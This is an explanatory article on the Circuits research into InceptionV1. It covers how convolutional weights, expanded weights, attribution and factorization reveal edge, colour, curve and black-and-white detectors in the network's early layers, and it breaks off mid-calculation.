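# Circuits in InceptionV1: how early visual features combine into object detectors

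## InceptionV1 and the idea of a circuit

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in image recognition. The network learned to recognise the categories from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, without hand-written rules. Training adjusted nearly seven million numbers, called weights, until the network usually ranked the right category near the top.

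A few years later, a small group at the AI company OpenAI asked whether a person could read those weights the way a programmer reads code. They published their answers in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021, as a series called the Circuits thread. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a circuit might consist of a wheel detector, a window detector, the car detector they both feed into, and the weights connecting them.

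### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, each 224 pixels on a side. A convolutional layer turns the stack of grids it receives into a new stack. Each grid in the new stack is a channel, or unit, and its numbers, the activations, measure how strongly one pattern is present at each place in the image. A unit's label gives its layer and channel number, as in mixed4b:409. The Distill articles usually call a unit a "neuron" and often shorten the label to 4b:409.

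To get a unit's value at one place, the layer takes a small window of the stack below, multiplies every number in it by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z_o(x,y) = b_o + Σ_i Σ_(dx,dy) W[dx,dy,i,o] · a_i(x+dx, y+dy)

Here o is the unit, (x,y) is the position, and i runs over the channels of the layer below. The offsets (dx,dy) run over the window, a_i is the activation of channel i, W holds the weights, b_o is a constant called the bias, and z_o is the unit's pre-activation. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero, so a_o = max(0, z_o). The same weights apply at every position in the image, so a unit responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears.

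A made-up unit with one input channel, brightness, can detect one kind of vertical edge using three weights in a row, −1, 0 and +1, and a bias of −0.2. Where the image is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9), the pre-activation is −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the unit fires. On an even grey, the weighted inputs cancel, leaving a pre-activation of −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the bright and dark sides are swapped, the pre-activation is −1.0 and the output is again zero. The bias sets how much contrast the edge must have for the unit to fire.

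The block of weights for one unit is its kernel. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes all the weights between two layers as a four-dimensional array indexed by relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid of numbers that can be printed as a picture. A positive number means that activity of the input unit at that offset excites the output unit, and a negative number means that it inhibits the output unit.

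A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value at one position. Receptive fields grow with depth: the kernel sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give imply a width of 7 pixels in the first layer, 19 in the third, and up to 91 in the fifth. A first-layer unit can respond to an edge or a colour, but detecting a curve with a radius of 60 pixels requires a larger receptive field.

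### The layers of InceptionV1

The Distill articles use the layer names in this table; Szegedy and colleagues give the sizes.

| Layer | Grid | Units | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | 7×7 convolution |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | 1×1 convolution |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | 3×3 convolution |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | Inception module |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | Inception module |
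| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14×14 | 512 each | Inception modules |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | Inception module |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | Inception module |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | Inception module |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | Inception module |

The grid shrinks wherever the network skips positions or applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After mixed5b the network averages each channel over its whole grid, and a final layer turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 category scores. Early vision is the thread's term for the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, which have 1,056 units in total.

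From mixed3a on, every layer is an Inception module, which runs four branches in parallel on the same input and concatenates their outputs. In mixed3b, a 1×1 convolution supplies 128 units, a 3×3 convolution 192, a 5×5 convolution 96, and a max-pooling step followed by a 1×1 convolution the last 64. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process patterns at several scales at once, but 5×5 kernels over hundreds of channels require a lot of computation. So they put a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution with few channels, in front of the larger kernels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, so each unit needs 25 × 32 = 800 weights instead of 6,400. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because these units connect to the previous layer only through the bottleneck.

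### Feature visualization

A weight, such as 0.3 between channel 57 and channel 342, means little to a reader who doesn't know what the two channels detect. The thread's main tool for this problem came from earlier work. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used optimization to produce an image for each channel of GoogLeNet.

Feature visualization changes an image while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to make the chosen unit respond more strongly, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Most of the published images were made by maximizing a whole channel, so the pattern appears all over the picture, but the same method works for a channel at a single position, a mixture of units or an output category.

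On its own, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suppressed this noise in two ways. They optimized the image's spatial frequencies, scaled to equal energy and with the colours decorrelated, instead of its raw pixels. Before each of the 2,560 steps, they also shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again, so that only patterns robust to these small changes could build up.

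Dataset examples, the ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most, show what accompanies the unit's activity, but several features may appear in them together. An image optimized to activate the unit can help show which of these features it responds to. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* gives the example of mixed4b:409, whose top photographs show dog heads. The unit might detect snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The optimized image contains eyes, snout and fur in a head-like arrangement. The procedure put them there because they raised the activation, which is evidence that the unit detects heads.

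A single image can also mislead. The plain visualization of mixed4a:143 looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. *Feature Visualization* added a term that rewards several images for differing from one another, and some of the results showed fur texture but no eyes. Photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, also suggested that it responds to fur texture.

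The appendix to *Feature Visualization* goes through the layers from mixed3a on. Small textures come first, then parts such as dog eyes in mixed4a, wheels and palm trees in mixed4c, and animal species in mixed4e. In mixed5b, the last layer before the classifier, the images turn into collages, and the appendix reports that the units there no longer match any particularly meaningful idea.

The circuit articles label units with feature visualizations instead of numbers. Voss and colleagues compare a trained network to a compiled program, where the weights are the machine instructions and anyone reverse-engineering the program must invent names for the values in its registers. Feature visualizations serve as automatic variable names. A good name helps a great deal but can still be wrong, and later experiments have found limits to how far one can trust these images.

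### The Circuits thread and its three claims

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain units by their weights and built the first tools for doing so. Gabriel Goh continued the work and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits. Nick Cammarata then traced larger and deeper circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a family of units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. These four and Michael Petrov made up OpenAI's Clarity team. The Circuits thread opened on March 10, 2020 with *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). It invited short articles on single circuits and critical comments from neighbouring fields, and anyone could join its open chat channel. Its organizers described the contents as early-stage exploratory research, and the articles of 2020 and 2021 should be read that way.

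The essay makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues call speculative. The first is that features are the basic unit of a neural network and that people can study and understand them. A feature is a number computed from the input. Inside the network, it corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. The simplest direction is a single unit, and most of the thread's examples are single units, but the definition also allows combinations of several units because some units respond to several unrelated things.

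The second claim is that the same holds for the connections. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, with features as its nodes and weights as its edges. Between two single units, the edge is the small grid of weights described above. Between two directions n₁ and n₂, it is the product n₁Wn₂ᵀ, which combines the layer's weights in the proportions that the two directions specify. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess but reported finding orderly, often symmetrical structures. They also pointed out that the claim is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

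Universality, the third claim, holds that analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The essay offers only what it calls anecdotal evidence for this. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, had been found in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, and in networks trained on photographs of places. The other two claims could still be true if this one is false, but researchers would then have to study each network separately. The essay compares its claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of Schwann's claims, but the third turned out to be badly wrong.

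According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 units "quite well", with around 80% coverage in early vision. The layer outputs in the table add up to only 5,808, so the 10,000 figure presumably includes bottleneck channels, among others. These are the team's own estimates, and there was no outside standard to check them against.

InceptionV1 is no longer a leading image classifier. The winning entry in the 2014 ImageNet contest left the right category out of its top five guesses for 6.67% of images, but it combined predictions from seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network given one crop had an error of 10.07%. A residual network won the next year's contest, and newer designs have long since outperformed both. Researchers still study InceptionV1 because so much is already known about it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton,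 2024) applies a newer method to the network and calls it "well-studied".

### Textures or objects

The thread joined an existing debate about how these networks recognize objects. Textbooks had long described them as building objects out of parts and parts out of edges. Some skeptics held that apparently meaningful units were misunderstood, or mattered less than uninterpretable ones. The objection that reached the press was that image classifiers recognize little more than texture.

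The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and tested people and four networks, including GoogLeNet, on them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 31.2% of GoogLeNet's. Training seems to matter more than architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a different network, ResNet-50, on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

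Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the test. The texture in the mixed images covered the background as well as the object, and it carried colour and bits of contour. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people.

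The two results conflict less than their titles do. Geirhos and colleagues count a region full of repeated bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a part as local shape. A network that recognizes eyes and wheels but is little affected by their positions could therefore come out as texture-biased in the first study and shape-reliant in the second. Both studies find that overall arrangement matters less than one might expect. Only the 2018 figures apply directly to InceptionV1, since Burgert and colleagues do not list GoogLeNet among their networks.

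Neither study looks inside the network, though, and a behavioural test cannot show what its units do. A network may contain a good detector for the shape of a car and still rely on other evidence for its final classification. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found shape features in deeper layers, but classification did not consistently use them. Olah and colleagues complain that the field lacks words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with an object.

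The weights of an individual unit can show whether it detects an arrangement of parts or only their presence. If a car unit has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its kernel and from wheel detectors in the lower part, it responds to windows above wheels. If the same weights are spread evenly across the kernel, it would respond just as well to a jumble of windows and wheels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) proposed starting the argument in earlier layers, with curves. Curve detectors are only a modest step beyond the widely accepted edge detectors, curves are easy to draw artificially, and the detectors are close enough to the input that every connection can be traced back to the pixels.

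## How a unit is linked to units in earlier layers

Tracing a unit back towards the pixels starts with the layer directly below it, and even this involves many weights. If one treats each bottleneck and the convolution after it as a single step, a unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 weights, and the 480 units of mixed3b together have about 1.1 million.

Researchers often print the weights of a network's first layer, because its input channels are red, green and blue and each kernel can be shown as a small colour picture. They seldom looked at the weights in deeper layers. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the team knew of no earlier work that mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. The article draws a comparison with neuroscience, where large projects map which cells in a brain connect to which. These maps don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits,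 or how strongly. In an artificial network the weights show both, and the difficulty is choosing which weights to look at and working out what they mean.

In the thread's basic procedure, a researcher studies one output unit at a time. The researcher ranks the units in the layer below by how strongly they connect to it, displays the kernels of the top few as small maps, and labels both ends of each connection with a feature visualization.

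### Ranking the input units

The strength of a connection is the L2 norm of its kernel, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

‖W(i→o)‖ = √( Σ_(dx,dy) W[dx,dy,i,o]² )

As before, i is the input unit, o the output unit, and (dx,dy) the position in the window. Squaring removes the sign, so inhibition counts as much as excitation. For example, suppose one invented 3×3 kernel has 0.5 down its left column, zeros in the middle and −0.5 down its right column. Its weights add up to zero, but its norm is √1.5, or about 1.22. A second kernel has 0.1 in every cell, so its weights add up to 0.9, but its norm is only 0.3. Ranking by the plain sum would discard the first kernel, even though it is the stronger of the two and the only one whose weights vary with position.

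The interactive diagrams in the thread list the 50 strongest inputs of a unit, and the printed figures often show five or six. The remaining inputs form a long tail of small weights. Voss and colleagues write that they don't know how much this tail matters. They suspect that some of it could be important, because some units respond to several unrelated things and have connections that are hard to sort out.

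They saw some hope in sparse networks, which have few non-zero weights and therefore no tail, but called it speculative to draw conclusions from them about ordinary, dense networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes up this idea for transformers, the type of network behind language models. It reports preliminary results with "bridges" that couple a sparse model to an existing dense one at each layer, to let researchers study the sparse model in place of the dense one. The thread itself studied dense networks and generally relied on the largest weights, though a large weight is not necessarily important.

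### Reading a kernel as a map

Because no activation is negative after the ReLU, a positive weight can only raise the output unit's pre-activation, and a negative weight can only lower it. If the top left cell of a kernel is positive, the output unit becomes more active when the input unit's feature appears above and to the left of the output unit's position. One cell in a mixed3b kernel corresponds to one step on a 28×28 grid, or 8 pixels of the image, so a 5×5 kernel covers shifts of up to 16 pixels in each direction.

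For example, Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 kernel that links an early curve detector in mixed3a to a later one in mixed3b with the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them, so the later unit responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same curve are negative.

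Other layouts are just as easy to read. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) finds that most of the conv2d2 inputs to mixed3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse, so the unit depends on how its inputs are arranged.

A unit whose kernels are mostly negative responds to the absence of something. Some units in mixed3a detect black and white this way, with nearly all their large weights being negative and coming from colour detectors. Since these inputs can only lower the pre-activation, the unit needs a positive bias or some weaker positive inputs to fire. A negative weight from a red detector means that red lowers the unit's pre-activation, but it doesn't make green raise it.

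All of these readings require labels, so the thread's diagrams place each input unit's feature visualization beside its kernel. They repeat this format for several inputs, a layout known in data graphics as small multiples. *Visualizing Weights* does this for mixed3b:342. When two families of units interact, such as early and late curve detectors, a grid with one family as rows and the other as columns shows all the kernels together, so a reader can check whether the weight pattern rotates with the orientation of the units.

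Working out what a unit detects from its weights depends heavily on labeling the earlier units correctly. Suppose a later unit had a strong positive weight, in the upper half of its kernel, from mixed4a:143, which appears to detect fur but whose plain visualization resembles a dog's head. A reader who mislabeled mixed4a:143 as a dog-head detector would conclude that the later unit detects a dog's head above something else, rather than fur above something else.

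### Expanded weights

The trained network doesn't actually contain the 6,400 weights that link a 5×5 unit in mixed3b to mixed3a, because the unit is connected to mixed3a only through its bottleneck. The Circuits thread usually skips the bottleneck's channels instead of studying them as units of their own, because the compression packs so much into so few channels that they often respond to several unrelated things.

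The jump requires multiplying two sets of weights. Let U[i,k] be the weight from input unit i to bottleneck channel k, and V[dx,dy,k,o] the weight from that channel to output unit o. The expanded weight is

W[dx,dy,i,o] = Σ_k U[i,k] · V[dx,dy,k,o]

Each term in the sum is one route from input to output through one bottleneck channel. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions, which can change the bottleneck's values.

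A small invented network illustrates both the use and the error. It has two input units, A and B, two bottleneck channels, p and q, and an output kernel with three positions. All biases are zero. A feeds p with weight 1 and q with weight 0.5, while B feeds p with weight −1 and q with weight 1.

| Connection to the output unit | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| from p | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
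| from q | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| from A, expanded | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| from B, expanded | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For example, the expanded weight from A on the left is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The last two rows show that the output unit prefers A on the left and B on the right. The rows for p and q don't show this, since each of those channels mixes A with B.

If A has an activation of 2 and B an activation of 1, both in the left position, channel p receives 2 − 1 = 1 and channel q receives 1 + 1 = 2. The output unit then receives 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0. The expanded weights give the same result, 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.0, because both channels are above zero and leaving out the ReLU makes no difference.

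The expanded weight gives the wrong prediction when only B is active, with an activation of 1 in the left position. Channel p receives −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, and q receives 1, so the output unit gets +0.2 instead of the predicted −0.4. B can inhibit from the left only by lowering p, which requires p to be active already. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* calls this kind of linearized connection "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour, but a reasonable guide to counterfactual influence, meaning the effect that lower-layer activity would have if the units in between were firing.

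In practice, researchers get the total weights from gradients instead of multiplying the matrices by hand. In a linear network, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is the total weight between them. The team therefore made a linearized copy of the network, removing each non-linear step or replacing it with its closest linear equivalent. Max pooling, for example, could become average pooling. They then had the software compute the gradient of one output unit at one position with respect to all activations in the chosen earlier layer. Voss and colleagues add that this method is practical for unfamiliar models, because a researcher doesn't have to find out where and in what form the program stores the weights.

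### Looking back two layers

The same method works over any number of layers. When two ordinary convolutions follow each other, the expanded weight at a given offset is a sum over all intermediate units and over all pairs of steps that add up to that offset:

W[d,i,o] = Σ_k Σ_e W₁[d−e,i,k] · W₂[e,k,o]

Here d and e are two-dimensional offsets, W₁ holds the weights into the intermediate layer, and W₂ holds the weights out of it. The resulting kernel is wider than either original kernel. For example, a 3×3 convolution followed by a 5×5 convolution, with no skipped positions or pooling between them, gives a 7×7 kernel.

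*Visualizing Weights* uses mixed3b:208 to show what this can add. The unit detects black and white in the centre of its window. Its five strongest inputs from the previous layer, mixed3a, all distinguish black and white from colour. Explaining the unit by these inputs is correct but somewhat circular, since they are black-and-white detectors too.

Expanding the weights back to conv2d2 removes the circularity. The article shows the 18 largest expanded weights, which together test for the absence of colour in the centre. Colour detectors in conv2d2 inhibit the black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, which excite mixed3b:208. A negative weight times a positive one is negative, so colour in the centre lowers the activity of mixed3b:208. The two-layer view replaces five intermediate units, each with its own list of inputs, with one short description. It omits the thresholds of those five units,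 so it shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

The expanded weights from conv2d1 to mixed3b:268 also form smooth, rounded lobes, which Voss and colleagues compare to drawings of electron orbitals. They say that this smoothness is typical of weights expanded over several layers and that they didn't pick the example for its looks. They aren't sure how to interpret it, and nobody has explained it well. The arithmetic alone should account for part of it, because each expanded weight is a sum over many routes through neighbouring positions, and such sums tend to blur sharp differences.

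### When expanded weights cancel

The errors described so far affect the size of an effect, or its sign in particular circumstances. For some units, the expanded weights are close to zero even though the influence is strong. The thread's example is mixed3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries between objects. Its strong inputs include high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. An object's edge may have the fine detail on either side, and mixed3b:345 takes positive input from detectors of both polarities.

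A simplified calculation, which is an illustration and not a measurement from InceptionV1, shows the problem. Let l be the amount of fine detail on the left and r the amount on the right. One detector computes ReLU(l − r), its mirror image computes ReLU(r − l), and the boundary unit adds them:

y = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

The output y is the absolute difference between l and r. With l = 3 and r = 1, the first detector gives 2 and the second gives 0, so y = 2 and the boundary unit fires. With l = 1 and r = 3, the first detector gives 0 and the second gives 2, so y is again 2. When both sides have the same amount of detail, y is 0.

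Without the ReLUs, the first detector gives 3 − 1 = 2, the second gives 1 − 3 = −2, and y = 0. The result is zero for any l and r, because each enters once with weight +1 and once with weight −1. With the ReLUs, more detail on the left raises y at a rate of 1 when l is larger than r, and lowers it at the same rate when l is smaller than r. These two effects never occur together, but the expanded weight adds them and comes out to zero, so someone who saw only the expanded weights would wrongly conclude that fine detail has no effect on the boundary unit.

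*Visualizing Weights* shows the same effect in the trained network. The unit conv2d2:89, which responds to fine detail, may strongly influence the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b:345. That influence disappears when one looks directly at the link between conv2d2:89 and mixed3b:345, which are two layers apart.

Such cancellation is probably not rare, since it can happen whenever a network detects two opposite cases separately and then adds them. For example, certain edge detectors in conv2d1 respond to an edge whichever side is dark, because they take input from pairs of first-layer units with opposite weights. To the extent that the pairs match, the edge detectors' expanded weights to the pixels must cancel. A near-zero expanded weight is therefore weak evidence that two units are unconnected, and it is worth checking the layer between them before concluding that they are.

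Voss and colleagues name several remedies, without working them out:

- Compute the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two units. In the illustration, this best case for l is +1, and the connection becomes visible.
- Compute the gradient on one particular image, with the ReLUs switched on or off as they are for that image. For l = 3 and r = 1, the gradients are +1 for l and −1 for r.
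- Collect such gradients over many images and factor them into a few typical cases. The illustration would yield two, one for detail on the left and one for detail on the right.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* takes the simpler precaution of handling positive and negative influences separately. In the illustration, l would then have a positive influence of 1 and a negative influence of 1, which would otherwise cancel to zero. Determining when each influence applies still requires actual images.

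### Weights and attribution

Weights belong to the network and stay the same for every photograph. They describe the effect an input unit has if it is active, but contain no information about whether it is active in a particular case. Attribution supplies this. For a unit and its direct inputs, the thread multiplies each weight by the activation it acts on:

A[dx,dy,i] = a_i(x+dx, y+dy) · W[dx,dy,i,o]

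The products add up to the unit's pre-activation minus its bias, so they divide that amount exactly among the inputs. In the invented network above, with A at 2 and B at 1 on the left, A contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and B contributes −0.4. If A's activation were zero, its attribution would also be zero, however large its weight.

Attribution across many non-linear layers is controversial because there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Attribution across one linear step avoids this problem, but a bottleneck complicates the calculation slightly because expanded weights leave out the bottleneck's ReLU. For example, when only B is active on the left, the expanded weight gives it an attribution of −0.4, but its real contribution is +0.2. The gradient for that specific input gives the right answer because it skips the channel that is off.

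The thread's study of curve detectors used attribution to identify what mixed3b:379 responds to in photographs. The unit responds to curves, such as the rim of a clock, but it could be mistaken for a clock detector because many of the photographs that excite it most strongly contain clocks. The researchers computed the attributions from mixed3a on such photographs, using absolute values so that inhibiting features would appear too. They then used feature visualization to turn the mixture of contributing units back into an image, and the resulting images showed the curves.

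A good explanation of a unit should be consistent with both its weights and its attributions. The weights apply to all possible images, including arrangements of features that no real photograph contains. Because attributions are computed on particular photographs, a researcher has to look at many of them before generalizing. If the weights suggest that windows above wheels excite a unit, attributions on photographs of cars can show whether the windows and wheels supplied most of its activity.

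### Summarizing many weights at once

Small multiples divide a unit's weights by input channel and show one map for each. The weights can also be divided by position. At each offset (dx,dy), the unit has one weight for every input channel, and this list of weights is a direction in the layer below. Feature visualization can produce an image for any direction, so it can produce one for each position in the kernel. The resulting grid shows what excites the unit at each position. For the car unit in mixed4c, the grid shows windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part.

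This display is compact and includes all the input units, even those in the tail. But if a unit responds at one position to several very different things, a single picture cannot show them separately, and *Visualizing Weights* warns against using it for such units. Inhibition is also hard to see, because the optimization lowers the activity of inputs with negative weights, and a reader would have to notice what is missing from the picture.

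Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) offers a way to keep several patterns apart. It approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. The thread uses a one-sided form:

W[dx,dy,i,o] ≈ Σ_f S[dx,dy,o,f] · C[f,i], with every C[f,i] ≥ 0

The number of factors f is small, often two or three. The channel factor C gives, for each factor, how much every input unit contributes to a fixed mixture. The spatial factor S maps where each mixture excites or inhibits each output unit. C has to be non-negative, but S may take both signs because the weights do.

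An invented example shows the effect of this restriction. Suppose a unit has three inputs and a kernel with three positions. Input 1 has the weights (0.8, 0, −0.8), input 2 has (0.4, 0, −0.4), and input 3 has (−0.6, 0, 0.6). Without the restriction, one factor would be enough, since the second kernel is 0.5 times the first and the third is −0.75 times the first. But that factor would subtract input 3 from a mixture of inputs 1 and 2, which is hard to picture. With the restriction, the factorization needs two factors. One contains inputs 1 and 2 and has the map (0.8, 0, −0.8), and the other contains only input 3 and has the map (−0.6, 0, 0.6). Each factor then stands for a group of units with the same role, and a feature visualization can show what the group has in common.

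The method can also factor several output units together, so that they share the channel factor but each has its own maps. The team used this to find that two mixtures, one of fine textures and one of coarse, account for much of the wiring of the high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* cautions that a clean factorization in InceptionV1 may partly reflect the architecture, because a bottleneck already forces a layer's expanded weights to be a product of two smaller tables. The team therefore repeated the analysis on networks without that bottleneck and found similar factors.

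One can get a quick look at an unfamiliar layer by factoring each unit's weights into three components and showing their maps as the red, green and blue channels of one small image. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, these images have orderly spatial patterns, which suggests that the units have learned something, but one can't tell what from the colours.

In the last convolutional layer, mixed5b, the same display shows horizontal stripes in many units, a pattern called weight banding. Petrov, Voss and colleagues suspect in *Weight Banding* (2021) that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the global average pooling after this layer would otherwise discard. Rotating the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, and removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19.

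Factors have several drawbacks. NMF groups input units whose weights have similar layouts, whatever those units detect. Applied to a boundary unit such as mixed3b:345, it puts detectors for both polarities into one factor because their weights are laid out alike, and that factor then has two opposite meanings. The network also applies ReLU to individual units rather than to factors, so a description of when a factor is "on" doesn't correspond to any step in the network's computation. And if a researcher factors every unit separately, each explanation uses a different set of mixtures, so the explanations can't be combined directly. Voss and colleagues see converting the factors back into units as the way to build a larger picture of the network.

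## Edges, colours and small shapes in the first five layers

Factoring compresses the weights between two layers, but anyone who wants to know what a layer contains still has to go through its units. Olah had set out to think at least briefly about every unit in InceptionV1. In 2020 he and the rest of the Clarity team published a survey of the 1,056 units in early vision, which sorts most of them into families, or groups of units in one layer that detect variants of the same feature. It isn't unusual for a dozen units to detect one feature in different orientations or colours.

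Three years earlier, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* had described the units of mixed3a and mixed3b as detecting local textures. Now examining each unit's weights as well as its visualization, the team found that the same layers contained detectors for curves, circles, triangles and object boundaries, and crude detectors for very small heads.

### Edge and colour filters

The first layer, conv2d0, works directly on pixels, and most of its units belong to two families. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the survey, puts their combined share at 85%, or about 54 of the 64 units. Colour contrast units respond where one colour gives way to a roughly complementary one, such as blue to yellow. Gabor filters respond to edges and fine stripes. The weights of an ideal Gabor filter form a wave that fades out away from its centre:

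G(x,y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

Here σ sets the size of the patch, and λ sets the width of one light-dark cycle. The phase, φ, sets where the stripes sit within the patch. This version responds most strongly to vertical stripes, and rotating the coordinates gives the other orientations.

The same two families dominate the first layer of every vision model the team had looked at, but InceptionV1's versions are messier than usual. The team guessed that the training signal had reached this layer only weakly. InceptionV1 predates the general use of batch normalization and Adam, which make deep networks much easier to train.

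### Complex Gabors

Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, because a single filter misses many edges of its own orientation. As stripes of the right width slide across a filter's patch, its weighted sum rises and falls like a cosine. The ReLU sets the negative half of each cycle to zero, and the opposite filter fires during that half.

In conv2d1, units called complex Gabors receive positive weights from both members of such pairs and from several Gabor filters with similar orientations. An idealized calculation shows what each addition contributes. It sets all weights to 1 and uses an angle θ for the position of the stripes, where 360° is one full light-dark cycle.

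| Position of the stripes, θ | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filter, after ReLU | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite filter, after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Sum of the pair | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A second pair, shifted by a quarter cycle | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Sum of both pairs | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Going from 0° to 180° swaps light and dark, and the first pair responds equally to both. It doesn't respond at 90°, but the second pair does, so the total varies only between 1 and 1.41. Real units have unequal weights and are imperfectly matched, and the team describes complex Gabors only as relatively insensitive to an edge's position and to which side is dark. The max pooling between the two layers probably also contributes to this insensitivity, since it discards the exact position of the largest value.

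The team counts complex Gabors as an early example of a "union over cases", a pattern in which detectors for separate cases feed one unit that responds to any of them. The circuit is unusually easy to read because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, so each connection is a single number instead of a map.

The name comes from the complex cells of the visual cortex. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978) tested these cells with pairs of bars and found that the responses depended on the bars' relative positions. The general pattern stayed the same wherever in the receptive field the bars appeared.

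Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, looked for units that respond to a periodic texture regardless of its phase. The low and intermediate layers of VGG-19 showed much more of this invariance than those of ResNet-50, although both networks had learned the same task. This is some evidence against the idea that the same early features form in every network. Unlike VGG-19 and InceptionV1, ResNet-50 has connections that skip layers.

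The rest of conv2d1 contains colour contrast units that tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0, Gabor-like units that are less selective for orientation, and units that detect coarser patterns.

### Lines, tiny curves and textures

Each unit in conv2d1 receives input from only one position in the layer below, so it can mix the features at that position but can't detect whether one feature lies beside another. Units in conv2d2 have 3×3 kernels and can combine edges from neighbouring positions into the beginnings of shapes.

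About 25% of the layer's 192 units, or roughly 48, are line detectors, which prefer one longer line to the repeated stripes of a Gabor pattern. Other units detect tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one detects a very tiny circle. In the feature visualizations, each small curve is visibly made up of short Gabor segments.

These units also respond to partial matches. A tiny curve detector still fires moderately when only part of its curve is present, such as when a straight edge runs tangent to it. Its activity therefore indicates that something curve-like may be there, and later layers have to combine several such responses.

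Many other units in conv2d2 respond to texture or colour. Some respond to hatching, others to fine or coarse texture, and colour centre-surround units compare the colour in the middle of their window with the colour around it. A few respond to different textures on the two sides of their window, as the high-low frequency detectors do in the next layer.

### Black and white

Mixed3a has a much wider variety of units than the earlier layers. It includes curve detectors, the fifteen units described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, and units that detect brightness gradients and several kinds of texture and fur. Many units from this layer on compare colour with the absence of colour, whereas the colour contrast units in earlier layers compare one colour with another.

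The black-and-white detectors, with their mostly negative weights, make this possible. The team summarizes their circuit as a logical formula:

NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 OR ...)

An invented unit with three colour inputs, each with weight −1, and a bias of 0.5 comes close to this formula. Its pre-activation is

z = 0.5 − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

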